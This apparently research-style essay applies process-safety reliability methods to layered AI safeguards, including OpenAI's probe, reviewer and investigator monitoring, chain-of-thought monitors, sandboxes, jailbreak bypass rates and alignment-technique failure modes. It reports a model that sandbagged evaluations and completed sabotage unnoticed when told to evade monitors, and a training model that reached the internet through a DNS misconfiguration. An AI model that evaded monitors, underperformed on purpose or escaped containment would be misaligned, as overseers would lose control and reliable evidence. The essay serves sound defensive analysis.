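NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes OpenAI's monitoring as four layers and details the first three. Lightweight classifiers called activation probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. An AI reviewer then reads the reasoning and actions in flagged cases, and an investigating agent examines whatever the reviewer finds suspicious.

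These are stages of one layer in the process-safety sense, because a harmful action can escape if the probes miss it, the reviewer clears it or the investigator dismisses it. They resemble the alarm and operator in the vessel example, where both had to work.

Suppose the probes miss 5% of harmful actions, and the reviewer and the investigator each miss 10% of those that reach them. Because later stages cannot find what an earlier stage has discarded, the system detects 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 77% of harmful actions, a risk reduction factor of about 4.3. Someone who mistook the stages for independent layers would multiply the miss rates and get 0.0005, a factor of 2,000. The later stages still save computing power and reduce false alarms.

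OpenAI partly addresses this by sending the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes don't flag. On the same figures, the sample raises the detection rate by only 0.2 percentage points, but it is more useful for estimating how much the probes miss. If the reviewer finds three harmful actions in the sample, the probes probably missed about 60. The estimate excludes harmful actions that the reviewer also misses, so it cannot reveal blind spots that the two share.

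Frontier training runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. This costs more but removes one way to miss an action.

A monitor must also act in time to earn credit. In August, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes after a concern arose, and expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a later "Control Room" can halt a research workload's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. Deciding to stop can therefore take far longer than stopping. An hour may be enough to interrupt a long intrusion, but it is too slow to stop an agent that deletes a database in one command. For Astra's public release, OpenAI added classifiers that stop suspicious activity automatically.

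### When the monitor reads the model's own reasoning

OpenAI treats alignment as the main protection against unauthorised actions by a model and monitoring as an additional one. The two share a source of evidence, because some monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. Such a monitor is most useful when alignment has failed, and its PFD then depends on whether the model still writes down what it is doing.

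The *Safety overview* reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. In OpenAI's ordinary alignment tests, however, Astra violated restrictions less often than its predecessor.

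Both results can be true, and together they could make the stack less safe. As an invented example, suppose the rate of harmful attempts halves from 2% to 1% of tasks, while the monitor's miss rate on those attempts rises from 10% to 30%. The share of tasks with an undetected attempt then rises from 0.2% to 0.3%. A developer should therefore test the monitor on the harmful attempts that alignment fails to prevent.

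One of OpenAI's September guidelines protects the monitor's independence by removing what common-cause analysis calls a coupling factor between training and monitoring. It recommends hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score the model during training. Otherwise, training could reward reasoning that looks harmless, and the monitor would lose its evidence even though its code hadn't changed.

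### An independence check for a typical stack

Ghanem lists six things that two AI components may share: training data, model ancestry, training procedure and vendor, surrounding tools and context, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. Using a different vendor removes only the shared training procedure and vendor, and part of the shared ancestry. IEEE 1012, an established verification standard, defines independence as technical, managerial and financial separation. Ghanem points out that two organisations could meet all three conditions and still license the same model.

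The table applies similar questions to five safeguards from one developer, so the shared vendor applies to every row. The answers are plausible defaults, not findings about a particular product.

| Pair | Base model | Training data | Infrastructure | Evidence | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and classifier | Often | Often | Yes | Yes | Often |
| Refusals and monitor | Often | Often | Yes | Mostly | Often |
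| Refusals and account controls | No | No | Partly | Sometimes | Rarely |
| Refusals and human review | No | Partly | Partly | Mostly | Sometimes |
| Classifier and monitor | Often | Often | Yes | Mostly | Often |
| Classifier and account controls | No | No | Partly | Often | Sometimes |
| Classifier and human review | No | Partly | Partly | Often | Sometimes |
| Monitor and account controls | No | No | Partly | Often | Sometimes |
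| Monitor and human review | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Often |
| Account controls and human review | No | No | Partly | Often | Often |

Refusals, the classifier and the monitor have the most in common. An activation probe is an extreme case because it reads the internal activity of the model it checks. Buying the classifier from a second vendor would change the entries for staff and perhaps infrastructure, but benchmark studies suggest it would reduce shared errors only slightly.

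Human reviewers do not share a base model with the automated layers, but they usually see only what a classifier or monitor sends them. They cannot stop an action that never reaches them, so the monitor and the reviewer form one layer. Ghanem notes that reviewers also become less independent if they read the machine's verdict before forming a view. A reviewer who received a random sample without the verdicts would be a better check, but could catch only failures in that sample.

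Account controls are the strongest candidate for separate credit because they can act on a customer's identity and history instead of the wording of a request. But their independence depends on where the risk rating comes from. OpenAI trains Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. If a classifier supplies that rating and misses the early signs of misuse, the same error weakens the other two safeguards, because the account keeps its access and the model doesn't start refusing the wider range of requests.

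On these defaults, the five safeguards count as at most two layers. The refusals, classifier, monitor and reviewer together count as one, and the account controls count as the other. The developer could earn more credit by testing how often the first four fail together.

Infrastructure needs a separate check for common-cause failure. OpenAI runs its research models in sandboxes that restrict their privileges, inside virtual machines, behind network barriers that cut the cluster off from the internet. On 20 September, before OpenAI had finished strengthening these systems, a model in training got limited internet access through a misconfiguration in DNS, the service that translates website names into addresses. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Nested barriers count as several layers against such a flaw only if at least one of them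 blocks name lookups that the others allow.

The Control Room is better separated in one respect. OpenAI built it into the system that runs the models, so a stop does not depend on each research job having a working shutdown mechanism, though it still depends on that shared system.

A shared supplier can also cause safeguards at different companies to fail together. If two developers hire the same contractor to run security tests, one badly configured test network could let both companies' models reach outside systems. An insurer or regulator who treated the two developers' test procedures as independent would be counting one procedure twice.

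### Seven alignment techniques, seven ways to fail

The same question applies inside a model, because developers may use several techniques to train it to behave safely. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven failure modes, which they define as conditions that give a technique a non-negligible chance of failing. The failure modes are:

- **Cost:** developers are unwilling or unable to accept the loss of performance or the expense.
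- **Capability:** AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps.
- **Deception:** models start pretending to be aligned early in training.
- **Collusion:** AI systems cooperate to defeat the oversight.
- **Emergent misalignment:** training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes harmful behaviour in other areas.
- **Evaluation:** checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.
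- **Generalisation:** good behaviour learned in training does not carry over to new situations.

Their summary table and their text disagree on a few entries. The table below follows the text.

| Technique | Basic idea | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | People rate the model's outputs | Capability, deception, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation |
| Learning from AI feedback | An AI rates the outputs against written principles | The same five, plus collusion |
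| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | The same six |
| Debate | Two AIs argue before a human judge | Capability, collusion, emergent misalignment, evaluation, generalisation; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers alter internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty | Deception, generalisation |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the results | Cost, deception, collusion, generalisation |
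| Scientist AI | A system explains and predicts but pursues no goals | Cost, capability; collusion unclear |

The first three techniques require few resources and fit current training methods, but they share five failure modes. Using all three would therefore add little protection when one of those failures occurs. As an example of a shared weakness, Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and adversarial training together failed to remove a hidden trigger from a model.

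Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because generalisation is the only failure mode that clearly affects both. However, nobody has shown that debate works in a state-of-the-art model or that the two techniques can be combined. Dung and Mai conclude that a technique that fails under different conditions from the others can deserve more research effort than a more reliable one that fails when they do.

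The comparison can identify common causes, but it cannot provide a phi or a PFD because it records only whether a condition could defeat a technique, not how often the condition arises or how often the technique then fails. Two techniques that share five rare failure modes could still be less correlated than two that share one frequent failure mode. Dung and Mai call the work exploratory and their list incomplete. They also leave out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls, so the result applies only to the trained behaviour in a stack, not to the layers around it.

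### Three safeguards that each miss 10%

Suppose a developer has a refusal-trained model, an LLM judge and a rule filter, and each misses 10% of dangerous requests. Multiplication gives a combined PFD of 0.001. If the first two are correlated with a phi of 0.43, the value for Yang's Haiku and Opus judges, they both miss:

0.1 × 0.1 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487

If the rule filter fails independently of the other two safeguards, all three miss 0.0487 × 0.1 = 0.00487 of requests. The last column of the table adds an attacker by assuming that 1% of dangerous requests use a method that defeats all three safeguards, such as a disguise that none of them can read.

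| Assumption | Risk reduction factor | With a universal bypass in 1% of requests |
|---|---|---|
| All three independent | 1,000 | 91 |
| Two correlated (phi 0.43), third independent | 205 | 67 |
| Related pair counted as one layer | 100 | 50 |
| All three fail together | 10 | 9 |

Counting the related pair as one layer understates the credit by a factor of about two, while assuming independence overstates it by a factor of almost five. The difference between these errors grows as the safeguards improve. If each missed 1% and phi stayed at 0.43, the correct credit would be a factor of about 23,000, compared with 10,000 under the one-layer rule and a million under independence.

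Yang measured the phi of 0.43 on written examples, with no attacker adapting to the safeguards, so it provides no evidence about the 1% bypass in the last column. Once such a bypass exists, the choice between the first three rows matters much less. A better judge cannot raise the factor above 100 unless it also blocks the bypass.

The rule filter's independence is also an assumption. If its miss rate is 20% on requests that defeat the other two layers, twice its average, the factor in the second row falls from 205 to 103. The one-layer rule would then be almost exactly right instead of cautious.

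### Does a PFD mean anything against an attacker?

All these figures face a serious objection, which is that AI failures are systematic. A model that mishandles dangerous requests disguised in a certain way will tend to do so whenever that disguise appears. Attackers look for such disguises and then reuse them. The proportion of dangerous requests that succeed therefore depends on who is attacking, what they have learned and which version of the model is running. There is no obvious reason to expect a PFD measured last month to hold today.

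According to OpenAI's system card, earlier models score poorly on its fixed set of jailbreaks partly because attackers designed the prompts to defeat those models. In another OpenAI test, attackers adjust their approach over several turns, and the model passes only if it resists every attempt allowed. The pass rate falls as more attempts are allowed, so the test produces a curve rather than a single probability of failure on demand (PFD).

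Repeated attempts can greatly reduce the protection that even a good stack provides. If 0.487% of requests get past all three safeguards and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 39% chance of getting through at least once. The risk reduction factor falls from 205 per request to about 2.6 per attacker. If the developer closes the account after five attempts, the probability is about 2.4% and the factor about 41. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn and some weaknesses recur. But the example shows that account controls can reduce risk by limiting attempts, even if they never assess a request's content. That benefit disappears if the attacker can easily open new accounts.

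Process safety partly answers the objection, because a cap on credited layers does not require a precise probability of failure on demand. IEC 61511 limits how many basic process control system layers a plant may credit, and the limit does not depend on measuring how often those layers fail together. A similar rule for AI could treat safeguards as dependent until the developer shows otherwise, and count those that share a base model, evidence or a vendor as one layer.

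The BPCS rule also allows fewer credits when the control system itself caused the event, and this distinction applies well to AI safeguards. OpenAI distinguishes serious cyber harm caused by a malicious user from harm caused by a model acting without authorisation. Trained refusals can count as a layer when a user makes the dangerous request, but they should get no credit when the model itself starts the harmful action, because its training has already failed. In the second case, a monitor that relies on the model's written reasoning should get little credit, and most of the credit would have to come from containment and from monitors that check actions against outside records.

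Caps can stop a developer from claiming a factor of 1,000 for three related models, but they cannot establish that the stack deserves even a factor of 10, which requires a PFD of 0.1 or less on a defined set of demands. A defensible claim would therefore report a capped factor for ordinary demands separately from the success rate of attackers with a stated budget, access and knowledge of the safeguards. Multiplying the layers' factors to get one figure for both would hide the more worrying result.

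### What functional safety standards would allow

Functional safety standards so far provide little basis for claiming a SIL for an AI safeguard. The first edition of IEC 61511 let plants accept programmable logic solvers for SIL 2 based on prior use, but only if the solvers contained no AI. The draft third edition of IEC 61508 treats AI as software.

If IEC keeps that approach, two AI classifiers would presumably have the same problem as two programs, because Annex D gives no β for the faults they share. The rule for combining elements could give two sufficiently independent classifiers one extra level of systematic capability, but two classifiers fine-tuned from the same base model would probably not qualify, because a fault in the base model could make both fail.

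Systematic capability also depends on evidence about how developers specified, built and checked an element. A neural network acquires most of its behaviour from training data, so reviewing its code reveals much less than it would for an ordinary program. The existing methods suit a rule filter better because engineers can read every rule, trace each one to a requirement and test it, although this does not show that the list of rules is complete.

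### Measuring joint failure

Developers could settle many of these questions by testing the whole stack. If it stops all of 2,300 representative dangerous requests, that supports a risk reduction factor of 1,000 with 90% confidence. Developers could easily run a test this large. OpenAI ran more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in one simulation of Astra's behaviour, though most of them were presumably harmless and would not count as demands on the safeguards.

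An easier method is to test the second layer on the first layer's failures. At Astra's 8.5% miss rate, about 1,200 jailbreak prompts would produce 100 that get past its refusals, which the developer could then run through the classifier. If the classifier missed 10, the joint miss rate would be 0.085 × 0.1 = 0.0085, a reduction by a factor of about 118. This estimate doesn't assume that the layers fail independently, because the classifier is tested only on requests that got past the model's refusals.

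The ratio that Ghanem proposes for a program's writer and checker can help explain such a result. If a classifier misses far more of the requests that defeated the model than of other, equally hard requests, the two probably share a weakness. Ghanem also suggests tests for particular kinds of overlap between the models, such as planting marked examples in public sources to see whether they enter both models' training data. These tests help a developer decide what to change, but how much credit to claim depends on the joint miss rate.

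Each further layer is harder to measure because fewer failures remain to test it on. In the example, only 10 requests get past both the refusals and the classifier. If a monitor catches all 10, the 90% upper bound on its miss rate for such requests is about 21%, which supports crediting it with less than a further fivefold reduction in failures. To support a tenfold reduction, the monitor would have to catch all of about 22 surviving requests, which would require some 2,600 jailbreak prompts at the start. The developer would also have to repeat the test after a significant change to any layer, using new attacks aimed at all the layers together.
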